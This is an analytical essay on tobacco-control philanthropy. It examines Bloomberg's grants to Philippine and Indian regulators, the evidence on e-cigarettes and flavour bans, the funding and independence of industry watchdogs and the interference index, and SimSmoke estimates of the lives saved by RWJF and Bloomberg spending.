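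Legislators accused the agency of breaking an ethics code that restricts gifts, an anti-graft law and a 1979 law on foreign agents. Vera Files reports that one of them, Jericho Nograles, called the grant an "attack on our independence." Ariel Ronquillo, a senior civil service official, told the committee that nobody had broken the law. He said the agency's charter allows it to accept grants and the ethics code has an exception for humanitarian ones. It would have been illegal for the donor to interfere directly in writing the rules, but he said that had not happened.

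The committee nevertheless concluded that officials "may be held administratively liable" under the ethics and anti-graft laws. It also suggested that The Union and Bloomberg might be liable as unregistered foreign agents, although it had never asked the justice department whether they were registered.

Its factual findings are more useful. The agency's managers acknowledged that the grant had paid for almost all the new staff, who did much of the research behind the new rules. The managers had not told the public about the grant when the consultation began. Companies affected by the rules had good reason to want to know who was paying the researchers, even if their work was fair.

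It is much less clear that the grant changed the rules. Savellano complained that the donors wanted poorer countries to ban e-cigarettes, and three Philippine health groups asked the agency for a total ban. The agency refused because the president and Congress had decided on regulation, and its December 2020 order regulated the products. Rodante Marcoleta, another legislator, replied that requiring manufacturers to pay for independent safety studies could amount to a ban. That could be true for small manufacturers, though a large tobacco company could afford the studies.

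Nograles also saw a pattern in the timing of the grants. He said the health department had received $192,000 around the time of an earlier e-cigarette order in 2014. Ana Rivera, a director at the regulator, said officials had written that order without outside money. The committee did not establish who was right, but it could have done so by comparing the dates and terms of the grant with successive drafts of the order.

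The critics had a better example in a 2010 circular restricting officials' contact with the tobacco industry. The health department issued it with the Civil Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees. The commission had also received a Bloomberg grant, and one of its commissioners told the committee that she could find no resolution authorizing its chairman to sign the circular. The committee did not show that the grant had paid for the circular, but an agency that polices officials' impartiality should be especially careful about taking money from one side of a dispute and limiting the other side's access.

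In its report, adopted in August 2021, the committee asked the state auditors to examine the foreign grants and called for a ban on undisclosed ones. By then the House had passed its version of a vaping bill. The final law, which took effect the next year, lowered the minimum age for buying e-cigarettes from 21 to 18 and moved responsibility for them from the drug regulator to the trade department. The inquiry discredited the regulator while the Senate was considering whether to take away its powers, though it did not start the legislative process.

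### What the treaty does and does not answer

Esperanza Cabral, a former Philippine health secretary, said that if Bloomberg's help was interference, so was American aid for every other health program. India and the Philippines had also promised to reduce tobacco use when they ratified the WHO treaty, in 2004 and 2005 respectively. Under Article 26 of the treaty, governments should mobilize private as well as public money to meet their obligations, especially in developing countries. This is a strong reply to the claim that the grants were illegitimate simply because they were foreign and private.

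The treaty is a weaker defense of particular policies. Under it, pack warnings should cover at least half of the main display areas and must cover at least 30 percent. An Indian committee recommended 50 percent, which would have met that standard, so the treaty cannot explain why India went to 85 percent. In 2014, the treaty's members invited governments to consider banning or regulating e-cigarettes. A government can therefore keep its promise in several ways, and a donor may influence which one it chooses.

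Bloomberg's defenders also point out that the tobacco companies lobby the same governments. PCIJ, a Philippine center for investigative journalism, reports that the country's Red Cross received millions of pesos from Philip Morris and an affiliate. Its chairman, Senator Richard Gordon, had defended taking tobacco money in a Senate debate, and he later voted for the vaping bill. Savellano was the only elected official among ten co-heads of the Philippine delegation to the treaty's 2021 conference. The delegation praised the industry's new products, and the health department publicly disowned the statement. (A CTFK program helped pay for PCIJ's article, as the article discloses.)

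The Indian state has its own financial interest in tobacco because public insurance companies own shares in tobacco companies, according to the Global Tobacco Index. Yet India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare has told parliament that the treaty and its guidelines prohibit government investment in the industry.

So without Bloomberg's money, these governments would still face outside pressure, and the industry would probably face less opposition. But the industry's lobbying doesn't excuse a regulator for concealing a grant. The objectors in both countries made a good case for disclosure, but their case that Bloomberg had dictated policy was weak.

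### The campaign against flavors

An e-cigarette heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and the user inhales the vapor. Because nothing burns, the user avoids most of the toxic substances in smoke. Researchers who agree that cigarettes are harmful disagree sharply about whether governments should encourage smokers to switch to e-cigarettes.

In September 2019 Bloomberg announced $160 million over three years to fight teenage vaping in the United States, his foundation's first tobacco program aimed at the country. CTFK coordinated the campaign, which sought to take flavored e-cigarettes off the market, pause online sales and end marketing that appealed to children. KFF Health News' *Bloomberg Targets Vaping Epidemic With $160M Push To Ban Flavored Cigarettes* reports that the money would also support states and cities if companies sued over their bans. Bloomberg promised another $140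 million in 2023, bringing his total commitment to $300 million, though the yearly average fell from about $53 million to $35 million.

Youth vaping was a real problem. According to Bloomberg Philanthropies, more than 3.6 million young Americans were vaping, use among high school students had risen 78 percent in a year, and 97 percent of young users chose flavors. In its announcement, it also cited more than 450 cases of lung illness, which the CDC later tied mainly to an additive in cannabis vapes. A ban on flavored nicotine products would not have removed that additive.

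Bloomberg himself overstated the evidence against vaping. "Vaping is as bad, if not worse, than smoking," he said, according to WABC's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $160 million to stop kids from vaping, using e-cigarettes* (2019). The year before, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, had concluded that e-cigarettes were probably far less harmful than cigarettes. A smoker who believed Bloomberg would have had no health reason to switch to vaping.

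### The case for helping smokers switch

In 2021, 15 former presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific society, argued for a change of emphasis. Their essay, *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* by Balfour, Benowitz and colleagues, appeared in the American Journal of Public Health. Kenneth Warner, one of the 15, had questioned the timing of ASSIST in 1988, when he was a government adviser. The essay was not an industry document, and some of its writers had consulted for companies whose stop-smoking medicines compete with e-cigarettes.

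The former presidents argued that American health organizations, politicians and journalists had concentrated on the danger of vaping to teenagers and neglected adults who already smoked. Most smokers believed that vaping was at least as dangerous as smoking, and measures meant to protect teenagers could make it harder for adults to quit. The former presidents acknowledged the risk to teenagers but wanted policymakers to weigh it against the deaths that switching to vaping could prevent.

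The evidence on quitting has since become stronger. In January 2025, Lindson, Butler and colleagues updated the Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* and found with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine patches or gum do, with roughly four more quitters for every 100 people who try. These results come mostly from trials with smokers who were willing to try quitting, so they don't show what happens when shops sell e-cigarettes to everyone, including people who never smoked.

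### The case for restriction

A teenager who would never have smoked gains nothing from a safer way of taking nicotine, and may become addicted. Nobody yet knows what decades of vaping do to the lungs and heart. *Vaping and harm in young people*, a 2025 review of reviews by Golder, Hartwell and colleagues, found that young people who vape are about three times as likely to go on to smoke as those who don't.

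It is hard to tell whether vaping causes the smoking, because teenagers who take risks or whose friends smoke are more likely to try both. Begh, Conde and colleagues found the same link among individuals in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (2025). Across whole populations, however, the evidence, which they rated as very low certainty, tended to show youth smoking falling as vaping rose. One would expect the opposite if vaping drew large numbers of teenagers into smoking.

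The flavor restrictions Bloomberg chose to fund should be assessed separately, because flavors attract adults as well as teenagers. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) compared Americans aged 18 to 29 in states with and without restrictions. Daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points where states restricted flavors, but daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, or about 61 extra daily smokers for every 100 fewer daily vapers. On those figures, a restriction does more harm than good in this age group if smoking is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as vaping, and most researchers think the ratio is far higher.

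States adopted the restrictions during the lung illness scare and just before the pandemic, both of which may also have affected smoking. The study also left out people under 18, and a restriction that kept many 14-year-olds from ever using nicotine could still be worthwhile. But supporters of flavor bans now have to show a benefit to teenagers large enough to outweigh the extra smoking among young adults.

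Restricting vaping may also bring less benefit now than in 2019. Youth vaping in the United States is at its lowest level in 12 years, according to *Youth vaping has collapsed, but lawmakers want $500 million to fight it* (Bentley 2026), published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. Bentley concludes that a proposed federal program against youth vaping is largely redundant. Supporters of restriction could answer that their policies caused the fall. Those policies probably contributed, but Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the pandemic kept teenagers apart soon afterward. Bloomberg's campaign operated in particular states and cities, so researchers could check whether vaping fell faster there.

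The choice between banning and regulating e-cigarettes may be different in poorer countries. Critics in Filter's *Will New Bloomberg Funds Spread Vape Bans in Low-Income Countries?* fear that Bloomberg's 2023 funding will promote bans in these countries, where 80 percent of the world's smokers live. Banning e-cigarettes where cigarettes are sold everywhere protects the more dangerous product from competition. But regulating e-cigarettes takes staff and laboratories that many governments lack. Rivera told the Philippine inquiry that her agency had to assess more than 15,000 flavors and the ingredients of e-cigarettes, and it had needed a foreign grant to hire people for the work.

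### Who pays the critics?

In 2017 Philip Morris International set up the best-known source of industry money for harm reduction, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation funded Knowledge-Action-Change, a British company whose 2021 report *Fighting the Last War* attacked the WHO's approach to tobacco and Bloomberg's influence on it. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it no longer takes tobacco money. Filter's publisher has also disclosed grants from tobacco and e-cigarette companies.

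These ties are a good reason to check what such critics report and what they omit. But the former presidents and the Cochrane reviewers, working without the industry's money, reached much the same view of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting, so the ties don't make the central argument false. The more extreme claims need separate support. Vaping360, a news site for vapers, warns that prohibition could send "millions" back to cigarettes. Friedman and colleagues' results support the direction of that warning but not the number. No company paid Bloomberg to say that vaping is as bad as smoking, but that claim has even less support.

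### Did the donor change anyone's mind?

To show that Bloomberg changed the movement's view, a researcher would need to know what each group said about e-cigarettes before its first grant. If groups that won grants then became more hostile to vaping than similar groups that applied and were rejected, the money probably contributed. A grant agreement requiring a group to oppose vaping would be more direct evidence, as would letters showing that a group lost funding because it disagreed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the Indian and Philippine investigators did not produce any such agreement or letters.

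The known timing suggests that Bloomberg backed a position CTFK already held. CTFK had prioritized children since 1996, and the 2009 law it campaigned for banned most flavors in cigarettes. In March 2018, a year and a half before Bloomberg's $160 million, CTFK sued the FDA to make the agency review e-cigarettes sooner. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Lung Association, which have their own members and income, joined the suit. This doesn't prove that CTFK itself acted independently, because Bloomberg was already funding its work abroad and it had a strong reason to avoid displeasing him.

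The tobacco control movement in Britain reached a different view of e-cigarettes. Action on Smoking and Health there, which is separate from its American namesake, gets much of its money from health charities and supports e-cigarettes as a way to quit smoking. But the difference in funders may not explain the difference in views, because Britain also limited the strength of nicotine liquids and had not seen a rise in teenage vaping like the American one in 2018.

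Bloomberg could have shaped the debate by affecting which arguments legislators hear, even if he changed no one's mind. He put $300 million behind one side, and his international grants exclude groups that take tobacco money. Scientists who favor vaping and refuse tobacco money have had no donor of similar size to pay for lobbyists, press officers or state campaigns. Legislators considering a flavor ban are likely to hear well-funded arguments from CTFK, which supports it, and from nicotine companies, which oppose it, but much less from people like the 15 former presidents.

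## Who pays for watching the tobacco industry, and how independent are the watchers?

Much of what the public knows about tobacco companies' ties to politicians, think tanks and critics of tobacco control comes from a few watchdogs. Bloomberg pays for several of them, including some that investigate his critics.

Monitoring the tobacco industry never ends, and it brings in no income because health ministries and campaigners get the findings free. Gilmore, Alebshehy and Bialous (2024) explain in *How Could We Establish Monitoring and Surveillance of Health-Harming Corporations* that it takes more effort than collecting ordinary health statistics, since companies often hide what they do. For *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) spoke to 29 advocates and researchers around the world, who reported legal threats, online harassment and death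 threats.

Governments have promised under the WHO treaty to support monitoring of the tobacco industry, but few pay for it. Gilmore and colleagues doubt that most governments should do the monitoring themselves, because officials are often the people the companies try to influence. They suggest a compulsory levy on the industry to pay for independent monitoring. In Thailand, a public fund called ThaiHealth supports a research center at Mahidol University that monitors tobacco companies, according to *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*. Elsewhere the money has mostly come from charities and foundations.

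Marchetti reports that an early example, the California Wellness Foundation, had spent more than $4 million by 1996, nearly all of it on the Proposition 188 campaign. Permanent monitoring of the industry needs a donor who will fund it for years, because unlike a single campaign, it can't end on election day.

### From a leak to a treaty

In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of confidential papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. One set, which included studies of nicotine's addictiveness, reached Stanton Glantz at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He gave it to the university library. The company sued to get the papers removed and lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to UCSF. The library showed the papers in a reading room, then released them on disc and finally online.

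Researchers published the first studies of the tobacco companies' internal papers in 1995. Congressional hearings and lawsuits then uncovered millions more, and the 1998 settlements forced the companies to make them public. In 2001 the WHO's member states recommended monitoring the industry. The treaty they adopted in 2003 includes Article 5.3, which obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. By 2025 nine countries had written the article into their own tobacco laws.

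Gilmore and colleagues credit the early research with helping to bring about the treaty and Article 5.3. They are not neutral, since Gilmore runs a monitoring group and Bialous works at UCSF. The leak was only one cause. Four states sued the industry in the same year, and litigation produced most of the documents that researchers now use. But the leak gave researchers the companies' internal documents before the lawsuits were settled, and the university's court victory kept them public.

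The tobacco companies could have taken the larger collection of their documents offline in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. To keep it available, the American Legacy Foundation gave UCSF $15 million to maintain a permanent archive and set up a center to study it. The foundation's money came from the Master Settlement Agreement, so the industry indirectly paid for the archive.

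Other donors paid to copy British American Tobacco's papers from a depository in England. In December 2011, UCSF announced a court order under which tobacco companies would pay $6.25 million to improve public access to their documents (UCSF 2011). UCSF's library then held 13.7 million documents, or 79 million pages.

Researchers still use the tobacco industry's internal documents. A bibliography from the ANR Foundation, the sister charity of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, lists papers published in 2026 on the industry's influence on breast cancer research and on attempts to place Juul e-cigarettes in popular media. The document library is harder to accuse of bias than the other watchdogs because no donor can change what the companies wrote, though researchers still choose which pages to quote.

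### The Bath group and STOP

The Tobacco Control Research Group at the University of Bath, in England, dates from 2007. It began monitoring the industry systematically in 2011 and opened its website, TobaccoTactics, in 2012. The site profiles tobacco companies and people connected to them. The charity Cancer Research UK supported it for years, and Tobacco Tactics' *About Us* also lists a British government research council among past funders.

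In March 2018 Bloomberg Philanthropies announced $20 million for a global watchdog called STOP (Stopping Tobacco Organizations and Products). That is slightly less than American cigarette companies spent on marketing on an average day in 2021. In August the foundation chose three organizations to run STOP: the Bath group, the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control in Thailand, and The Union. They shared a three-year grant of $15 million, according to WHO's *Bloomberg Philanthropies selects Global Centre for Good Governance in Tobacco Control*. Vital Strategies joined under The Union's part of the grant and later became a partner.

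In 2023, Bloomberg extended its funding of the Bath group to December 2024, according to the University of Bath's *Funding boost for the Tobacco Control Research Group*. STOP was still publishing in November 2025.

Investigations often start with a small news item. *A "willingness to be orchestrated"* describes a case in which Bath researchers noticed an article that mentioned a British ambassador at an event celebrating a tobacco company's expansion in Jordan. British policy and the treaty both discourage such appearances. The researchers found little public information about why the ambassador had gone, so they looked further and published the case in a journal. The group also passes findings to campaigners, journalists and officials, sometimes before peer review.

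STOP has also published a list of nearly 100 groups in 27 countries that it says support the industry. According to Vital Strategies' *Close to 100 groups in 27 countries exposed for supporting industry efforts*, some of the groups appear independent but lobby for tobacco companies or defend them in public.

### How the interference index works

STOP's best-known product is the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which rates how well governments keep tobacco companies out of health policy. It began as a survey of Southeast Asia in 2014 and covered 33 countries in its first global edition, in 2019. The latest edition, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), covers 100. Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation support the index.

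On the Tobacco Industry Interference Index, each country gets 0 to 5 points on each of 20 questions, and a higher total means more interference. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the index's seven categories.

| Category | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's part in making policy | 4 | 20 |
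| Industry charity and sponsorship | 1 | 5 |
| Benefits to the industry, such as delays and tax breaks | 2 | 10 |
| Unnecessary contact with officials | 3 | 15 |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | 10 |
| Conflicts of interest | 3 | 15 |
| Lack of preventive measures | 5 | 25 |

Scorers in each country use only public information, which for most countries in the 2025 edition covered April 2023 to March 2025. Most scorers are groups that campaign against smoking, such as Action on Smoking and Health in the United States. Others are universities and consultants, and the Bath group scores Britain. Brunei's health ministry scored its own government, which ranked first with 14 points.

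The Dominican Republic had the worst score, 98, followed by Switzerland with 96 and the United States with 94. Of the 90 countries also in the previous edition, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* reports that New Zealand's score worsened by 34 points, the most of any country, and that it fell from 2nd place to 53rd.

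The Hill's *Tobacco industry's policy interference on the rise* gives the American score as 89, while the global report gives it as 94. This is probably because one question, about delegates to treaty meetings, does not apply to countries outside the treaty. The global report seems to drop that question and rescale the other 95 points to 100. Its summary table gives China 60 points because it leaves out the total for preventive measures, but the ranking uses the full score of 73.

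### What the scores measure

More seriously, the index does not clearly separate interference from policies its compilers dislike. New Zealand's result worsened partly because its government repealed strong tobacco laws and halved the excise tax on heated tobacco products. The government had used industry arguments and ignored its own officials' advice on the tax, so there was good reason to suspect industry influence. But a government can repeal a law for its own political reasons, so the repeal alone does not show that a company was behind it.

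The report also praises 46 countries for resisting the industry's "narrative on harm reduction" and banning e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products. A government that allowed e-cigarettes because of the independent evidence that they help smokers quit could appear to have given in to the industry. The index supports Bloomberg's position on this issue, which is the one on which his critics most distrust his grantees.

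A country's openness also affects its score. The University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* explains that a higher score means researchers have uncovered more evidence of interference. Gray, who wrote the 2023 American report, notes that the US constitution protects much of the lobbying the treaty forbids. Lobbyists there have no need to hide it, so researchers can find more evidence. The index penalizes secrecy, but secrecy can also hide misconduct that would have raised a country's score in other categories.

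A country's total score can be misleading. China's government owns the national cigarette monopoly, and China received the worst possible score for the industry's part in making policy, yet its total of 73 is much better than the American 94. The answers to individual questions, which readers can check against the cited sources, are more useful than the ranking.

### One funder for watchdogs and campaigners

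Bloomberg funds the researchers who monitor the industry, the groups that campaign with their findings, and the index that grades governments on the results. These bodies also rely on one another. The index cites TobaccoTactics, for example, and the group behind that site supplies the index's British score. A legislator who hears the same claim from all of them may think several independent sources agree.

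The watchdogs don't always disclose who funds them. Gilmore and colleagues argue that universities and nonprofits should lead the monitoring and that governments should help pay for it. They declare no conflicts of interest in their article, although Bloomberg was then paying Gilmore's group to do such monitoring.

Vapers' advocates have complained about both the funding and the research. One, quoted by Planet of the Vapes (2020), said that a Bath study had labelled groups on Twitter inaccurately instead of discussing what they posted. Vaping Post published the claim that Bloomberg's grant had prejudiced the Bath group's work. The complaint about labels is worth taking seriously. A note on TobaccoTactics warns that people mentioned on the site do not necessarily take industry money, but a reader who misses it could easily assume that they do.

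The Bath group has good replies to doubts about its independence. It states on its Tobacco Tactics website that its funders had no input into the research or its conclusions. The group was investigating the industry with Cancer Research UK's support years before STOP existed, so Bloomberg did not create its point of view. For the British index it used parliamentary documents, registers of interests and lobbying records, which its critics can check. Much of its work is also peer reviewed, though the early findings on its website may not have been.

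The courts provide the strongest outside support. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major American cigarette companies had carried out a fifty-year scheme to defraud the public, as Schillo and colleagues recount. The judge was independent of Bloomberg, and the companies' lawyers could contest every accusation. The ruling makes it reasonable to distrust the industry, but it does not prove that a particular vapers' group works for the industry.

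These replies defend the watchdogs' accuracy better than their choice of what to investigate. The Union managed the Philippine drug regulator's undisclosed grant and also helped run STOP, but legislators sympathetic to the industry were the ones who exposed the grant. A watchdog paid by Bloomberg has little reason to look for secret money from Bloomberg, even if everything it publishes about tobacco companies is true.

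### Does exposure change policy?

Gilmore and colleagues say that countries with the most successful tobacco policies also have active monitoring, but acknowledge that little research has examined how monitoring changes policy. A strong health movement could explain both. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* (Matthes, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) likewise found little research on whether efforts to counter the industry are effective. The University of Bath's *Major funding announcement puts Bath TCRG at centre* says the group exposed industry evidence meant to derail plain cigarette packaging in Britain. Britain did adopt plain packaging, but it might have done so without the group's work.

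Lee and colleagues compared 30 countries' scores in the 2019 index with their later tobacco policies. A country with 10 more points of interference scored about 0.9 points lower on a 6-to-29 scale of MPOWER policies, and its daily smoking rate was 1.7 percentage points higher. The policy result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the index had no clear link with tobacco taxes. Because the study measured interference rather than monitoring, it does not show whether exposing interference strengthens policy.

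Recent cases are mixed. Uruguay had the largest deterioration in the 2023 index and the largest improvement in 2025, and a court there suspended a decree that had weakened the plain packaging law. New Zealand was near the top of the index in 2023, but its next government repealed the country's strongest measures. In Malaysia, parliament passed a law without a proposed ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2007 onward. A deputy health minister later told parliament that the tobacco and vape industry had successfully lobbied against the ban.

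## How many lives did each philanthropic dollar save?

RWJF spent nearly $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009. That works out to from $334 to more than $1 million per death averted, depending on how much credit the foundation gets and how far into the future one counts. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how many of the new taxes and smoking bans would have passed without the foundation.

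The best-known estimates of lives saved for both RWJF and Bloomberg come from SimSmoke, a simulation model of how tobacco policies change the number of smokers and deaths. It can estimate the effect of a cigarette tax, but it can't show who got the tax passed.

### How SimSmoke works

The model divides a population by age, by whether people are current, former or never smokers, and, in some versions, by sex. It then advances one year at a time, accounting for births, deaths, young people who start smoking, smokers who quit and former smokers who relapse. Each year's changes depend only on the group a person is in at the time, which makes the model a first-order Markov process.

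A policy enters the model as a percentage cut in smoking, called an effect size, which the modelers take from published studies and the advice of experts. In the US version that Chaloupka and colleagues used in 2011, a 10 percent rise in the price of cigarettes has these effects:

- 6 percent fewer smokers under 18
- 3 percent fewer aged 18 to 24
- 2 percent fewer aged 25 to 34
- 1 percent fewer aged 35 and over

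A complete ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars cuts smoking by 10 percent, with the workplace ban accounting for seven of the ten points. While a policy is in force, it also makes people less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. When a state adopts two policies, the second affects only the smokers who remain after the first, so cuts of 10 percent and 5 percent reduce smoking by 14.5 percent, not 15.

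The model estimates deaths from smoking by comparing the death rates of smokers and people who never smoked. If 2 percent of smokers aged 65 die in a year, compared with 1 percent of people that age who never smoked, then smoking causes 1,000 deaths that year among 100,000 such smokers. A policy that reduced their number to 90,000 would avert up to 100 of those deaths, but fewer at first, because people who have just quit still have a higher risk of dying than people who never smoked.

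The modelers run the simulation once with the policies and once without them, and the difference is the estimated effect. They have checked the US model against actual smoking rates from 1993 to 2008. This tests only the run with the policies, because nobody can observe what smoking rates would have been without them.

The results also depend on the assumed effect sizes. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* describes a later version, which assumes that a 10 percent price rise cuts smoking among people under 18 by 4 percent instead of 6. The National Academies point out that SimSmoke doesn't account for how heavily people smoke or how smoking patterns differ between generations. CISNET (2012), a network of cancer modelers, lists "justification of policies by policy planners and advocates" among the model's possible uses. Many people who quote its results want large numbers, though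 that doesn't make the model wrong.

### Sixty thousand deaths or two million

RWJF's outside reviewers asked Chaloupka to run SimSmoke for their 2011 retrospective on the foundation's tobacco work. He compared the policies governments adopted between January 1993 and June 2009 with a scenario in which no state changed its smoking laws and neither the states nor Congress raised cigarette taxes. He also estimated the effect of the Master Settlement Agreement, after which companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. *IMPACT*, a set of slides (Chaloupka 2011), gives the main results.

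| Policies counted | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 | Deaths averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State smoke-free laws | 1,685,363 | 18,937 | 673,854 |
| State and federal taxes | 2,424,914 | 16,714 | 893,824 |
| Both | 3,969,225 | 39,183 | 1,567,061 |
| Both, plus the settlement's price rise | 5,332,504 | 60,451 | 2,094,112 |

These figures are much less precise than they look. For example, the estimate of deaths averted by 2010 by taxes and smoke-free laws together is about 3,500 higher than the sum of their separate estimates, although the model should make it slightly lower.

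The total number of deaths averted by 2063 is 35 times the total by 2010, mainly because smoking takes decades to kill. Higher prices affect teenagers most, and a 15-year-old whom a tax kept from smoking in 2000 will not turn 60 until 2045. The policies also discourage each new generation from smoking, so the difference in the number of smokers between the two simulations grows from 5.3 million in 2010 to 12 million in 2063. About 97 percent of the deaths averted come after 2010, so they were a forecast when Chaloupka published them.

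The forecast depends on cigarette taxes keeping up with inflation until 2063, which may take new campaigns. It was also for about 36 million Americans to be smoking in 2063, even with the policies. By 2023 the number was already down to roughly 28 million, or 10.8 percent of adults. If e-cigarettes or later policies would have led many smokers to quit anyway, the earlier taxes and bans will avert fewer deaths than forecast.

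On the other hand, Chaloupka and colleagues left out local taxes and smoking bans, advertising campaigns, help with quitting, and deaths from secondhand smoke. They also used fairly low estimates of how often smoking kills. They believed their totals were too low.

The reviewers also made a cruder estimate, quoted by Open Philanthropy, that there would have been 11.4 million more adult smokers in 2009 if Americans had kept smoking at the 1990 rate. They called this an upper bound on the campaigns' effect, since smoking might have resumed its long decline without them.

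### Dividing $700 million by the deaths

The simplest calculation is to divide RWJF's $700 million by the number of deaths averted. In the first column of results below, the foundation gets all the credit, and in the others it gets 10 percent and 1 percent.

| Deaths counted | 100% of the credit | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2010 | $11,600 | $116,000 | $1.16 million |
| By 2063, without the settlement's price rise | $447 | $4,470 | $44,700 |
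| By 2063, with it | $334 | $3,340 | $33,400 |

There is a good case for leaving out the settlement's price rise, because state attorneys general won the settlement by suing the companies and RWJF was not a party to the lawsuits. CTFK took part in the 1997 talks, but Congress never passed the resulting deal.

The 2011 retrospective puts the cost at $29 per potential year of life saved. At that rate, $700 million would save about 24 million years of life, or 11.5 years for each of the 2.1 million deaths averted by 2063. The $29 figure therefore seems to be based on the long-run forecast, with the settlement included and all the credit given to RWJF. If RWJF received 10 percent of the credit, the cost would be $290 per year of life, and at 1 percent it would be $2,900.

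The $334 and $29 figures also exclude other funders' spending. In the decade after the 1998 settlement, the states spent $6.5 billion on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008). California spent $1.8 billion between 1989 and 2004, more than twice RWJF's total, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Study Finds California's Tobacco…* (2008). Adding the states' $6.5 billion to RWJF's $700 million raises the $334 to about $3,400 per death averted.

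RWJF contributed just under 10 percent of that combined sum. It may deserve a smaller share of the credit, because the sum leaves out ASSIST, the health charities and the American Legacy Foundation. It may also deserve a larger one, because RWJF paid for campaigns to change policy, while much of the states' money went to advertising and services that Chaloupka's estimate doesn't count.

In these figures, a death averted in 2060 also counts as much as one averted in 2005. Economists usually discount later benefits, often by 3 percent a year. If the average death averted comes 40 years after RWJF spent the money, discounting at that rate raises the $334 to about $1,090. Even people who reject discounting when lives are at stake should give less weight to a forecast for 2060, because so much could change before then.

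Finally, the calculation takes too little account of trends before 1991. The Philanthropy Roundtable points out that smoking had declined quite steadily since the mid-1960s and doubts that anyone can tell what would have happened without RWJF. SimSmoke allows for part of that decline, because its simulated smokers keep quitting at the usual rate even without new policies. But its comparison scenario has no new cigarette taxes after January 1993, which is very unlikely. More than ten states a year raised their cigarette taxes between 1955 and 1971, and many did so again from 1982, partly because they needed money. If half of the later increases and smoking bans would have happened anyway, the cost per death averted doubles.

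### Why the reviewers would not divide the credit

Attribution means deciding how much of an outcome would not have happened without a given funder. The retrospective's reviewers gave up on dividing the credit. In its summary of their work, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation says the analysis instead "focuses on what they did together."

Chaloupka and colleagues could not model the effect of funding national organizations such as CTFK, or how RWJF and the federal agencies reinforced each other's work.

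More data would help with these problems but would not settle how to share the credit. Suppose a tax campaign needs $300,000 from RWJF for organizers and $100,000 from the Cancer Society for lobbying, and would fail without either. Each donor can truthfully claim the tax would not have passed without its money. If both take full credit, the total is 200 percent. Now suppose a third donor would have covered either gift if it had been withheld. Then neither gift made a difference to the result, even though together they paid for all the work. Dividing the credit in proportion to spending makes the shares add up to 100 percent, but it doesn't show what would have happened if a donor had kept its money.

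The reviewers could not separate RWJF's contribution from that of its partners, and this did not surprise them. The foundation's strategy was to bring in partners, so they reasoned that the more it succeeded, the harder its own contribution would be to identify. That may be true, but it would be just as hard to identify the contribution of a foundation that added very little to a busy field.

The historian Benjamin Soskis wrote the 2013 review for Open Philanthropy. It was a rough draft, and the few public health experts he contacted did not reply. He read RWJF's own accounts and evaluations of its main programs, then looked for mentions of the foundation in histories of the fight over tobacco. He concluded that RWJF's sources were relatively good at showing that the policies had improved health, but not at showing how much the foundation had done to bring them about.

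The evaluations often quoted leaders in the field who called RWJF's support indispensable, but many of them depended on its grants, and Soskis found little testimony from inside government to support their claim. The histories hardly mentioned the foundation, which he considered important evidence in itself. This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the main histories, Richard Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes*, came out in 1996, too early to judge most of the grants. Political historians also tend to write about senators and lawsuits rather than who funded coalitions.

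Soskis suggested using local newspapers and interviews with officials to study how particular states passed their laws. The history of Montana's tax increase is this kind of evidence, but even that leaves RWJF's role unclear.

RWJF's money may have been well spent even if the foundation deserves little of the credit for the deaths averted. The federal advertising campaign "Tips from Former Smokers" cost about $48 million in 2012, and the CDC estimates that it helped avert about 17,000 premature deaths. The agency puts the cost at about $2,200 per death averted, though dividing the two figures gives about $2,800. RWJF would match $2,800 if it deserved 12 percent of the credit for the deaths averted by 2063. US agencies commonly approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. By that standard, RWJF's money was well spent even if it deserved only 0.1 percent of the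 credit, which would put the cost at $334,000 per death averted. The case that RWJF's tobacco work was worth funding is therefore much stronger than the case that it saved lives for $334 each, which requires giving RWJF all the credit.

### Bloomberg's 35 million lives

When Bloomberg announced another $420 million in February 2023, CTFK leaders Myers and Richardson credited his initiative with "helping to save over 35 million lives" but did not give a source (*Michael Bloomberg and Bloomberg Philanthropies Continue Their Lifesaving Leadership*, 2023). The number probably comes from a series of studies that used a simpler version of SimSmoke. One estimated that policies adopted between 2007 and 2014 would avert 22 million deaths, and the next added 14.6 million for 2014 to 2016, for a total of 36.6 million.

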